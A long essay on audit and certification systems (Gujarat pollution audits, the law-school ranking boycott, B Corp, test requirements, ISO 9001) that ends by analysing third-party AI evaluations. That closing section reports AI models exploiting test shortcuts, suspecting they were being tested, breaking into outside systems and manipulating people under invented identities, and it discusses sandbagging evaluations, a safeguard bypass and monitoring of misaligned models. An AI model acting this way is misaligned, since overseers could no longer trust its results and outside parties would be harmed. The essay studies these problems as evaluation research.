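Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement reduced such false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

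Six months after the last audits, the plants with the new audits were also polluting less than those under the old system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because they released less into the water. The dirtiest plants cut back most, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

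The trial is strong evidence that the same auditors, applying the same standard, can produce much more honest reports when the firms they check no longer choose and pay them. It can't show which of the four changes made the reports more honest, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Auditors' readings rose sharply when they began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this helped, but the researchers had not randomised the timing of that change. Two years is also too short to tell whether plants and auditors would have found ways around the rules.

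A plant could hardly have made these changes alone. A strict auditor would have reported its violations while equally dirty neighbours reported none. The regulator acts on violations, and in the year before the trial it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants. An owner who thought the audits worthless still had to buy one, and had good reason to choose a lenient auditor. The regulator could remove the disadvantage of hiring a strict auditor by imposing the new rules on many plants at once.

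Back-checks work unusually well for pollution because a second team can sample the same chimney or drain a few days later and expect a similar reading. A second rating agency can also grade the same bond, but if the two disagree, investors may have to wait years to learn which was right.

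## What happened when someone left first

If firms keep a certificate they doubt because customers would think worse of them without it, firms whose quality nobody questions should leave first. If they keep it because other firms do, each departure should make the next one easier. Law schools, a soap company, universities and tens of thousands of ISO 9001 holders have all given up a shared standard, and their experience partly tests both explanations.

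### Yale leaves the law-school ranking

The magazine U.S. News & World Report has ranked American law schools since 1990. Applicants, employers and alumni take the ranking seriously, and before 2022 most schools answered a long annual survey for it, often including figures they gave nobody else.

Yale Law School had come first in the U.S. News ranking every year when it announced on 16 November 2022 that it would no longer submit data. In *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report*, its dean, Heather Gerken (2022), objected that the magazine effectively counted graduates as unemployed if they were on Yale's own public-interest fellowships or studying for a PhD. It also ignored loan forgiveness when it calculated student debt. Test scores and grades made up a fifth of the ranking, which pushed schools to spend scholarship money on high scorers instead of poor students. Gerken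 wrote that deans had repeatedly asked for changes and U.S. News had refused.

Harvard followed Yale the same day and Berkeley the next, according to TaxProf Blog's *Updated U.S. News Law School Rankings Boycott Scorecard*. Stanford, Columbia and Georgetown had joined by 19 November. A week after Yale's announcement ten schools were out, all but one of them in the top 14, according to ABA Journal's *More top law schools boycott US News rankings*. TaxProf Blog (2022) counted 13 by 3 December. In the end, Chicago and Cornell were the only top-14 schools that said they would keep taking part, according to ABA Journal's *Last T14 law school announces stance on US News rankings*.

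Schools further down were more reluctant. The dean of George Mason's law school, then tied for 30th, pointed out that most students don't go to a top-ten school and still look to U.S. News for guidance on the others. Above the Law (2022), a legal news site, reported a similar argument from the ranking's defenders, who said that the ten schools that had left were only about 5 percent of the 196 listed and that schools without a famous name relied on the ranking to attract students. The interim dean at UCLA, ranked 15th, had expected to join the boycott until he looked into how U.S. News might fill the gaps in its data and began to fear that his school would drop, though UCLA did join later.

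He had reason to worry. Spivey Consulting's *How does U.S. News actually rank law schools?* explains that when a school didn't report a figure and no public source had it, U.S. News usually entered a value one standard deviation below the national average. If schools spent $50,000 per student on average, with a standard deviation of $10,000, a school that didn't report its spending was assigned $40,000. This worked while the schools that didn't report were few and mostly near the bottom. The same penalty would have pushed Yale, Harvard and Stanford far down the list, and readers would probably have lost faith in the ranking rather than in the schools.

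U.S. News changed the formula instead. In a letter to deans of 2 January 2023, which appears in Spivey Consulting's *Official U.S. News Statement on Law School Rankings Methodology Changes* (2023), it promised to rank every school, whether or not the school answered its survey, using data that the American Bar Association already required schools to publish. It would also count school-funded fellowships and further study in full and give less weight to reputation. ABA Journal's *US News changes its rankings system amid boycotts* reports that U.S. News also dropped student debt and spending per student, which the association did not collect.

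U.S. News dropped the figures that only schools could supply, which had made up 19 percent of the formula. It also cut the weight of reputation, grades and test scores, and moved most of the freed weight to results after graduation. Employment ten months after graduation rose from 14 to 33 percent of the formula, and employment and bar-exam results together now make up 58 percent.

Yale got much of what it had asked for within seven weeks, although U.S. News put off giving credit for loan forgiveness and need-based aid. Gerken told the New York Times that watching the magazine make its decisions had "only cemented" her decision to leave.

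Once U.S. News had promised to use public data for every school, a school risked much less by not answering its survey. In an ABA Journal poll that January, which TaxProf Blog reported, 25 of 110 schools said they would not submit the survey and 22 were undecided. About 60 eventually didn't submit it, though not all in protest, since a few low-ranked schools had failed to supply data for years. This increase still fits the bandwagon model, in which cautious firms move only after eager ones have made it safer.

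Many of the schools that left later came back. TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* (2025) lists 62 boycotting schools for the edition published in 2023 and only about 40 for the one published in 2025. All twelve of the top-14 schools that announced a boycott in 2022 were still on the list three editions later. Of the schools that had dropped off the list, only Vanderbilt had ranked in the top 30. Staying away was evidently easier for the famous schools than for the rest, even after the magazine removed the main penalty.

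Law schools that boycotted the U.S. News rankings still faced a small penalty. Excess of Democracy's *Did "boycotting" the USNWR law rankings affect those schools' peer scores?* examined the part of the ranking based on academics' ratings of one another's schools. U.S. News discarded the ratings that boycotting schools had submitted. Those schools' own scores then fell by an average of 0.043 points on a five-point scale, while other schools' scores fell by less than 0.01. The discarded ratings probably included each boycotting school's favourable rating of itself, which would help explain the drop.

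Yale shared first place with Stanford in 2023, 2024 and 2025, then fell to joint second in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* (2026) attributes the fall partly to employment. Among 2024 graduates, 98.4 percent of Stanford's and 96.2 percent of Yale's were in long-term, full-time jobs or further study. The boycott may have contributed, because U.S. News responded to it by more than doubling the weight of employment. But boycotting schools still fill most of the top places. Penn came joint fourth in its fourth year of withholding data, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026).

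The ranking has survived with somewhat less prestige. ABA Journal's *Stanford tops latest US News law school rankings* reports that 157 of 198 schools answered the survey for the 2026 edition. It adds that 58 percent of law-school admissions officers told the test-preparation company Kaplan that the rankings had recently lost some prestige, up from 51 percent in 2023. A critic quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Law School Boycotts Made the U.S. News Rankings a Joke* (2025) thinks applicants are worse off because U.S. News no longer has the inside information that made its list useful.

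The law schools that stopped cooperating with the U.S. News ranking, such as Yale, couldn't get off it. Applicants therefore never had to decide what an unranked school was worth, as buyers must when a supplier drops a certificate. Cornell's dean had predicted that schools would stay ranked, saying in ABA Journal's *Which law schools are now boycotting US News rankings?* that U.S. News didn't need anyone's permission to rank a school. (Cornell had said it would keep taking part, but TaxProf Blog lists it among the schools that withheld data.)

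### The highest-scoring B Corp

Dr. Bronner's, a family-owned soap maker in California, gave up its B Corp certification. B Lab, a nonprofit, certifies companies as B Corps if they meet its social and environmental standards. Until 2026, a company needed 80 out of 200 points and could make up for a weakness in one area with points from another.

Dr. Bronner's joined in 2015. In 2022 it scored 206.7, more than the supposed maximum, according to its own announcement (Dr. Bronner's, 2025). The next-highest company scored 189.4, and the median company that completed the assessment scored 50.9.

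Dr. Bronner's objected to sharing a logo with multinationals. B Lab had certified Unilever Australia and Nespresso in 2022 and Nestlé Health Sciences in 2023. Dr. Bronner's argued that large food and cosmetics companies do most of their harm in their supply chains, on the farms and in the mills that produce cocoa, palm oil or cotton. It wanted B Lab to require such companies to get credible outside certification for all their major supply chains.

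Dr. Bronner's spent almost three years trying to change the standard before it left. In June 2022 it joined other B Corps in an open letter about the multinationals. Modern Retail's *As Dr. Bronner's drops its B Corp status* (2025) reports that 30 B Corps supported a petition against Nespresso's certification that year. In January 2023 Dr. Bronner's wrote privately to B Lab's leaders, saying it would probably not renew unless the revised standard was satisfactory by 2024. It announced its departure on 11 February 2025, with its fee paid until September, and began removing the logo from its packaging and marketing.

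Dr. Bronner's was able to leave for two reasons. First, it had annual revenue of about $209 million and a brand that shoppers already knew. Its chief executive, David Bronner, says "our brand strength is enough" in the BBC's *The global environmental award hit by accusations of greenwashing*. Second, its score of 206.7 points gave buyers no good reason to suspect that it was leaving because it couldn't reach 80. That kind of suspicion makes it hard for a firm to leave an empty certificate, where buyers had to be more than 75 percent sure that the firm had left on principle.

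This protection depended on B Lab publishing exact scores, which make it easier for a certifier's best clients to leave. If B Lab had reported only a pass, Dr. Bronner's would have held the same certificate as a company with 81 points and would have needed some other way to show the difference.

Very few companies followed. Dr. Bronner's set up a rival scheme, the Purpose Pledge, whose members promise to pay living wages and keep their supply chains clean. Bronner told the BBC in 2025 that 14 other companies had signed. B Lab then had more than 9,600 members, up from 3,735 in 2020. A British pet-food company, Scrumbles, also gave up its certificate that year and donated the £8,500 renewal fee to charity. Its co-founder complained that B Lab put membership growth ahead of sustainability.

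No public figures show what leaving cost Dr. Bronner's. The chief executive's confidence is weak evidence, because he would be unlikely to predict a fall in sales just after dropping a certificate.

B Lab did tighten its standard. From 2026 it replaced the points system with minimum requirements in seven areas, including human rights and climate action, so a company could no longer make up for failing in one area by doing well in another. It also introduced third-party verification and required companies to keep improving. But Dr. Bronner's departure can't have started the reform, because B Lab had published a draft for public comment in January 2024, more than a year before the company's announcement. The complaints of 2022 and 2023 might have helped, although the head of B Lab's British arm told the BBC that the new rules were not aimed at big business.

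Dr. Bronner's did not get its main demand, tougher supply-chain rules for multinationals. Bronner says the company would rejoin immediately if B Lab imposed them. If the new system has no overall score, the next excellent company to leave will also find it harder to prove how well it performed.

### When applicants couldn't sit the test

Many American universities used to require applicants to take a standardised test, either the SAT or the ACT. Critics had long said the tests favour wealthier students, who can pay for tutoring. In this case the universities were the gatekeepers rather than the ones being tested, so they could end the requirement themselves.

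In 2020 the pandemic closed test centres, and hundreds of colleges stopped requiring scores, according to Higher Ed Dive. No college had to go first. An applicant without a score also had an innocent explanation, much like the sellers in Dye's model who have no evidence to show.

Most of the universities discussed here became test-optional, so applicants could choose whether to send scores. The University of California eventually went further and stopped considering scores at all. Its faculty senate had voted 51–0 in April 2020 to keep the tests, and its governing board, the Regents, overruled the senate a month later, according to the test-preparation company Applerouth.

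Universities began requiring the tests again after everyone had stopped. If they had required them only because their competitors did, they should have been content to stay without them, just as neither supplier in the earlier table wanted to return to the old certificate alone after both had changed. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) restored its requirement in 2022. Dartmouth and Yale announced the same in early 2024, though Yale at first let applicants choose among several kinds of test. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported Penn's decision in February 2025 and lists Stanford, Harvard and Cornell among the others. Columbia became the last of the eight Ivy League universities to restore its requirement in June 2026, and Notre Dame followed in September.

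Universities that reinstated test requirements said the scores had turned out to be useful. When Harvard changed its policy, Fortune (2024) cited a report by the economist Raj Chetty and other Harvard professors, which found that scores were "highly predictive" of what happened to students after college and that tests were important for identifying talented students from schools with few resources. Columbia had dropped its requirement provisionally because applicants had few chances to take a test, according to its *Update on Columbia College and Columbia Engineering Testing Policy* (2026). A faculty review lasting several years then concluded that scores were "a useful indicator of potential student success", according to Bloomberg Law's *Columbia Moves to Require Standardized Tests Again* (2026).

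Notre Dame reviewed several years of its admissions data and found a strong correlation between test scores and later classroom performance, according to the university's *Notre Dame to reinstate standardized testing requirement for fall 2028 applicants*. It also concluded that without a test requirement, admissions officers were especially likely to overlook applicants from rural areas, low-income families and families where nobody had been to college.

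The last finding is nearly the opposite of what critics expected, but it has a plausible explanation. Suppose a student scores 1350 on the SAT at a rural school where the average is 950. An admissions officer who knew both numbers would be impressed. But the student sees that most people at her chosen university scored above 1450, so she doesn't send her score. The officer is left with good grades from a school he has never heard of. A student at a famous private school loses less by leaving out her score, because the officer already knows what grades from that school mean.

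This evidence is limited because the universities were judging their own policies and announced conclusions more often than they published data. A test that predicts grades well can also still reward expensive tutoring. These universities are among the most selective in the world, and a college that accepts most of its applicants may learn much less from a score. Even so, after several years of admissions without a test requirement, the universities could make a comparison that was impossible in 2019, and they brought the requirement back even though many people disliked it.

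The old requirement therefore doesn't look like lock-in for these universities, because most of them apparently didn't prefer having everyone drop it. Some of the later ones to reinstate it may have been copying Harvard and Yale, as organisations often do when they don't know what works, but that can't explain why MIT reinstated it two years earlier.

The University of California is still deciding whether to bring back the tests. About 3,000 of its roughly 26,000 faculty have signed open letters asking it to do so, and officials have sped up their review (Open Campus, 2026). The Regents are expected to receive recommendations by spring 2027, according to Compass Prep's *UC Testing Policy Current Status* (2026), and the university's *Undergraduate admissions policies* rules out any change before June 2027.

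### Quiet departures from ISO 9001

Most firms that give up ISO 9001 don't announce it. *A survey on ISO 9001 decertified companies* (Delfino, Peixinho and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 60,000 firms drop out each year, roughly 18 percent of those due to renew. The latest available data are from 2015, and the figures include firms that lost the certificate against their will.

Delfino and colleagues contacted a random third of 237 Portuguese firms that had lost the certificate in 2015 and got 27 usable answers. Firms could give several reasons for losing it. Sixteen said the benefits didn't justify the cost, and ten mentioned Portugal's economic crisis. One had ended its contract with a brand that required the certificate. Only six of the 27 said that pressure from clients had been a reason for getting certified.

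Eight firms said they had not met the standard's requirements, so a buyer who suspects a supplier dropped its certificate because it couldn't pass the audit will sometimes be right.

Most of the firms reported no harm to their performance after leaving. Those that did seem to have been the ones that cared most about external benefits, such as a better image or a larger market share. This suggests that the certificate is worth having mainly when outsiders pay attention to it, though a sample of 27 firms is only weak evidence. Earlier studies also suggest this. One of those reviewed by Delfino and colleagues concludes that firms leave mainly because their customers have lost interest in the certificate.

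The financial studies disagree with each other:

| Study | Firms | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Alič (2014) | 291 Slovenian organisations that lost the certificate in 2009–12 | Most had worse financial results afterwards, and up to 45 percent closed within four years |
| Cândido and colleagues (2016) | 143 Portuguese firms that lost it, matched with similar firms | No significant difference in profitability or sales growth afterwards |
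| Cândido and colleagues (2021) | 278 Portuguese firms first certified in 2008, of which 23 lost it in 2011 | No significant difference in performance between certification and the decision to renew |

Failing firms probably account for much of the Slovenian result. A company running out of money has good reason to stop paying auditors, and it may soon close whether or not it keeps the certificate. There were many such companies in the years after the financial crisis.

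*The Financial Impact of a Withdrawn ISO 9001 Certificate* (Cândido, Coelho and Peixinho, 2016) addresses this problem by comparing each firm with others of similar size and profitability. That makes it better evidence of what leaving does to a firm. But the comparison covers only firms with published accounts, so it may miss firms that closed right after leaving.

Cândido, Coelho and Peixinho's later study, *Why firms lose their ISO 9001 certification* (2021), tested whether firms leave because certification has disappointed them financially. It tracked 278 firms for two years after they were certified, while all of them still held the certificate. The 23 firms that later lost it had done about as well financially as the 255 that kept it. With only 23 leavers, the study could have missed a modest difference.

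Cândido, Coelho and Peixinho also studied Portuguese firms that regained the certificate after at least a full year without it, in *Recovering a lost ISO 9001 certification*. These firms did no better afterwards than similar firms. The certificate seems to have made little financial difference to many small Portuguese companies.

These firms resemble the garden-furniture maker whose customers never asked to see her certificate. They don't meet the first condition for lock-in, because they could leave the standard on their own without losing much. We can learn little from these studies about the fittings maker, who renews every time and so never appears in a sample of leavers.

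### Who can afford to go first

Yale and Dr. Bronner's could leave safely because they already had good reputations. The Portuguese firms were not as well known, but many of them seem not to have needed a reputation, because neither their customers nor anyone else important to them was asking for the certificate. In 2020 the universities could drop the tests without either advantage, because the pandemic made it safe for all of them at once. This was the only one of the four cases in which a common shock coordinated the departures.

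None of these departures ended a standard. U.S. News made the quickest and clearest concessions, and it also needed the leavers most. It relied on law schools for data, and a list with Yale in 40th place would have looked absurd. When Dr. Bronner's left, B Lab lost one of its thousands of members and a score it could boast about. Firms that quietly let their ISO 9001 certification lapse don't ask anyone to change the standard, so even 60,000 departures a year put little organised pressure on ISO or the registrars.

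Followers also protected the leavers less than the bandwagon model might suggest. Harvard followed Yale within hours, but the main protection for later leavers was the publisher's decision to rank every school from public data. Dr. Bronner's left with hardly any others following.

All this evidence comes from organisations that chose to leave, or at least from those that remained visible afterwards, so it probably makes leaving look cheaper than it is. Suppose a hundred firms dislike a certificate. Ten would lose nothing by dropping it, and the other ninety would each lose €70,000 a year. Only the ten leave, so anyone who studies them will conclude that leaving costs nothing and that the ninety who stayed are satisfied with the certificate.

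Involuntary departures show more clearly than voluntary ones what those who stay are afraid of. U.S. News also ranks high schools, partly on results from Advanced Placement courses, college-level classes with a national exam. In 2026 New York State did not allow those results to go to the magazine. Wooten (2026), in *Many Western New York high schools plunge in U.S. News rankings*, reports that several of the region's highest-ranked schools fell thousands of places. Unlike Yale, these schools did not get a new formula in time to save their rank.

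## What third-party AI evaluations do and why they are doubted

An outside evaluation of an AI model often produces only a few pages of findings, which the developer includes in a longer document of its own. There is often no certificate like the ones ISO 9001 auditors issue, or rank like the ones U.S. News publishes. In September 2026, METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, released findings of this kind on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1.

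METR assessed how well the model could do AI research and development. A model that is very good at this could help its developer build more powerful models faster than anyone can check them. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one employee who follows the subject. METR also drew on what it already knew about earlier models.

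Then METR ran a few tests itself. For ten business days it could send the model tasks over the internet and read the reasoning the model wrote before answering. One task was to do open-ended research and write a report. Another was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

METR drafted a summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final text. METR did the work unpaid. Anthropic published the summary in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks. There, Anthropic concluded that the model's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research was in line with current trends, and said METR's findings were consistent with this. METR's agreement would be stronger evidence if less of its information had come from Anthropic, but METR was open about what it had relied on.

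### Who tests and who lets them in

Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, studies whether models might deceive their developers or secretly work against them. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release. All of them can test an unreleased model only if its developer voluntarily gives them access.

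Taxpayers fund the two government bodies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), a critical essay, says that METR accepts no cash from AI companies but uses their models for free in its research. Some other evaluators get money from the companies they test, so the auditee-pays arrangement exists in this field but is not universal.

Evaluators gained much deeper access in the autumn of 2026, after several companies pledged in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

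According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other organisations on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company. They can examine selected versions of models saved during training, some of the training data and the records of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

### Four kinds of check

A capability test, one of several activities called "evaluation", measures the best performance a tester can get out of a model, so the result depends heavily on the tester's effort. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking test by the UK institute in which models could use up to 10 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. When the institute raised the limit to 100 million, performance improved by as much as 59 percent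 and was still rising. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the test allowed too few tokens.

A safeguard test measures how well the protections around a model withstand attack. When the UK institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found a single technique that defeated them across all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. A low score on a safeguard test is a warning, unlike a low score on a capability test, which is usually reassuring. The two tests can also interfere with each other, because a model that refuses a dangerous task scores the same as one that can't do it.

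In a review of a risk report, the developer argues in writing that the danger from its models is low, and outsiders judge whether the evidence supports that argument. The outsiders do not necessarily run tests for the review. METR did this for Anthropic in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and has done it several times since. A reviewer can accept the conclusion but not the argument for it, as METR did with the February 2026 report. Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and relied partly on a survey about how people used them. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests and on the lack of public reports of the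 model automating a key field of research.

A frontier AI audit covers much more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines it as rigorous outside verification of a leading developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using non-public information. An auditor would examine models the company uses only internally, how well it protects them from theft, and who decides whether a model is safe to release. The paper concluded that no audits in this full sense existed yet. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in this direction, which assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using in their own work.

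### Practice at the end of 2025

Brundage and colleagues also surveyed outside assessment as it stood in December 2025, along seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What they found |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse and inconsistent. System cards often left out the methods and sometimes the evaluator's name. |
| Access | Most evaluators could only send a model inputs and read its outputs. |
| Rigour | Methods and effort varied widely, and few evaluators or companies published a detailed account of the threats they had in mind. |
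| Standardisation | Common standards were at an early stage. Most work took place under confidential, one-off contracts. |
| Continuous monitoring | Evaluations were snapshots. Companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators back in. |
| Scope | Evaluators mostly tested models and seldom looked at safeguards, management or safety culture. |
| Scale and independence | Participation was voluntary and limited to a few developers, whose goodwill evaluators needed. |

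The paper's contributors include staff of METR and Apollo, which carry out these evaluations. These staff may know the weaknesses of the work better than anyone, but their organisations would gain if companies bought more audits.

Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs are their own loose estimates:

| Level | Time and access | Cost | Feasible when? (as judged in January 2026) |
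|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly outside access to one system | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least, with internal documents, staff interviews and deeper access to several systems | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
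| 4, very high | Continuous, with unannounced inspections and checks on the computer hardware | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced AI companies.

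At level 1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They can find a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, but they would miss a model the company hasn't mentioned. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and check whether staff followed the release rules. Only level 4 would give confidence in the findings even if a company with ample resources were determined to deceive its auditors. When the paper appeared, only the weakest level was ready, so a developer unhappy with existing evaluations could not have ordered a much better kind.

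### Doubts about what the tests measure

Many of the tests have become too easy for current models. If every new model scores 95 percent on a hacking benchmark, it no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a moderately capable one. A chief scientist at the network company Cisco calls this "a crisis in benchmarking" in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, and suspects that some developers train their models on the benchmarks themselves. Harder tests are expensive to make. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that someone had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking test. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

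A score can also reflect something other than the ability the test is supposed to measure. METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a person. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at first appeared to manage tasks of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that it had completed some of them by exploiting shortcuts in the test. OpenAI reports that the estimate was about 6 hours without those successes.

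Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and might then behave better or perform worse than they otherwise would. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance by indicating to it that high scores might delay its release or lead its developer to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52 percent of the samples, its written reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected a test, compared with none of the comparison samples without that threat. This makes its reassuring scores weaker evidence of how it would behave if it did not suspect a test.

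Even an accurate test can miss a problem if it is run too late. Evaluators have mostly examined the finished model shortly before release. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it had already taken steps to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the incident supports the argument.

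Brundage and colleagues describe several related mistakes. An evaluator may correctly find that a company's best-known model is well controlled but miss a riskier one that only the company's employees use. Or the company may add a tool to the tested model or loosen a filter a week later, so that the finding no longer applies.

### Doubts about the evaluators

Other complaints are that evaluators lack the time and access to do the job properly, whatever test they use. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Several often share one connection to the model and reach its usage limit before they can finish a large test. Given how much the UK institute's results improved with a bigger budget, short tests probably understate what some models can do. The auditors in Gujarat had a similar problem when plants paid them too little to take all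 the readings.

Evaluators also make mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems, all during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a faulty setup gave it access to the open internet.

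Anthropic's own checks also had a gap. It found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search left out other transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission while collecting transcripts for METR, and this led it to the fourth incident. The outside review was therefore useful before the reviewers had read anything. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

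Government testers have had accidents too. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (Moody, 2026) describes an incident at the UK institute in which AI agents under test invented human identities and used them to manipulate people.

The sharpest complaint is that evaluators are too close to the companies. SE Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a building with some of them. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also thinks that refusing cash means little if METR accepts free use of models that would otherwise be expensive. He adds that METR recently received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a large funder whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, had funded the programme.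 Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but says he can't prove it.

The social ties and small staff are reasonable grounds for concern, and METR itself discloses the ties. The funding argument is weaker, because an indirect grant from people who own shares in a company is not the same as a fee from that company.

### Does the company change anything?

Some organisations held environmental certificates that barely affected their daily work. This would have worried an outside evaluator less if somebody had watched that work. Until recently, hardly anyone watched the daily work at AI companies. A model might pass every test while the company ignores its own rules for when to release it, and a level 1 audit would probably not reveal this.

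Some evidence suggests that evaluations lead to changes. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK and US government bodies found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed. Anthropic also planned to correct its February 2026 risk report after METR's criticism. But correcting a report, or even a flaw in one model, is easier than changing how a company makes decisions under pressure to release a product. Nobody has yet published a study of AI evaluations like the one in Gujarat, where researchers measured whether plants with better audits polluted less.

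### METR's review of October 2026

The clearest public example of a qualified endorsement comes from three METR researchers. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models being misaligned, or pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. One of the report's eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to cause great harm unnoticed. Others are that severe, hidden misalignment running through a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's monitoring and other controls would probably limit the damage from several less pervasive kinds of misalignment.

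Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their agreement with Anthropic predated METR's employee-like access. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not alter its conclusions.

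Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

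Their reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, the next model may not be safe, even if Anthropic keeps every safeguard in place. An argument based on good monitoring would have stayed valid for longer.

Because evaluations may fail to detect a high risk, a reassuring result is limited evidence that the risk is low. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is high. A company's methods would produce a reassuring result 90 percent of the time if the risk were low, and 70 percent of the time if it were high. After a reassuring result, the chance that the risk is high falls only from 20 to about 16 percent.

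METR learned more about Anthropic once it had deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could not discuss, but readers cannot check that evidence themselves and have to trust METR's judgement of it. METR also warned that much of the redacted material could be interpreted in several ways.

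### Misleading or merely imperfect?

Some critics think these evaluations do harm by making the public feel safer than it should. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges calls the comparison a malicious lie, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor and the supervisor has legal authority. On this view, a better test wouldn't help, because METR has no power to act on what it finds.

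Anthropic replies that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore shows the information to outside evaluators, who can publish their conclusions. It says they should have the right expertise and hold no shares in the company. This is a fair defence of using evaluators, but it doesn't address the objection about power.

In its playbook, OpenAI accepts that scores can mislead and asks evaluators to report more about how they got them. It wants reports to state whether the test was meant to find the limit of a model's abilities, compare models or test safeguards. They should also give the tools and budget the model had, and explain how the evaluators looked for shortcuts, refusals, leaked answers, faulty questions and deliberate underperformance. Much of this is good advice whoever gives it, but the playbook leaves open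 how to test for misalignment and doesn't discuss how much time evaluators should get or who decides what they may publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by leading developers, has taken a similar approach and issued initial best practices, which Brundage and colleagues count among the field's recent improvements.

Evaluators mostly answer that their work is flawed and that they need more access to improve it. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how much access they have gained so far. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice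 of evaluators, but thinks the agreements fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

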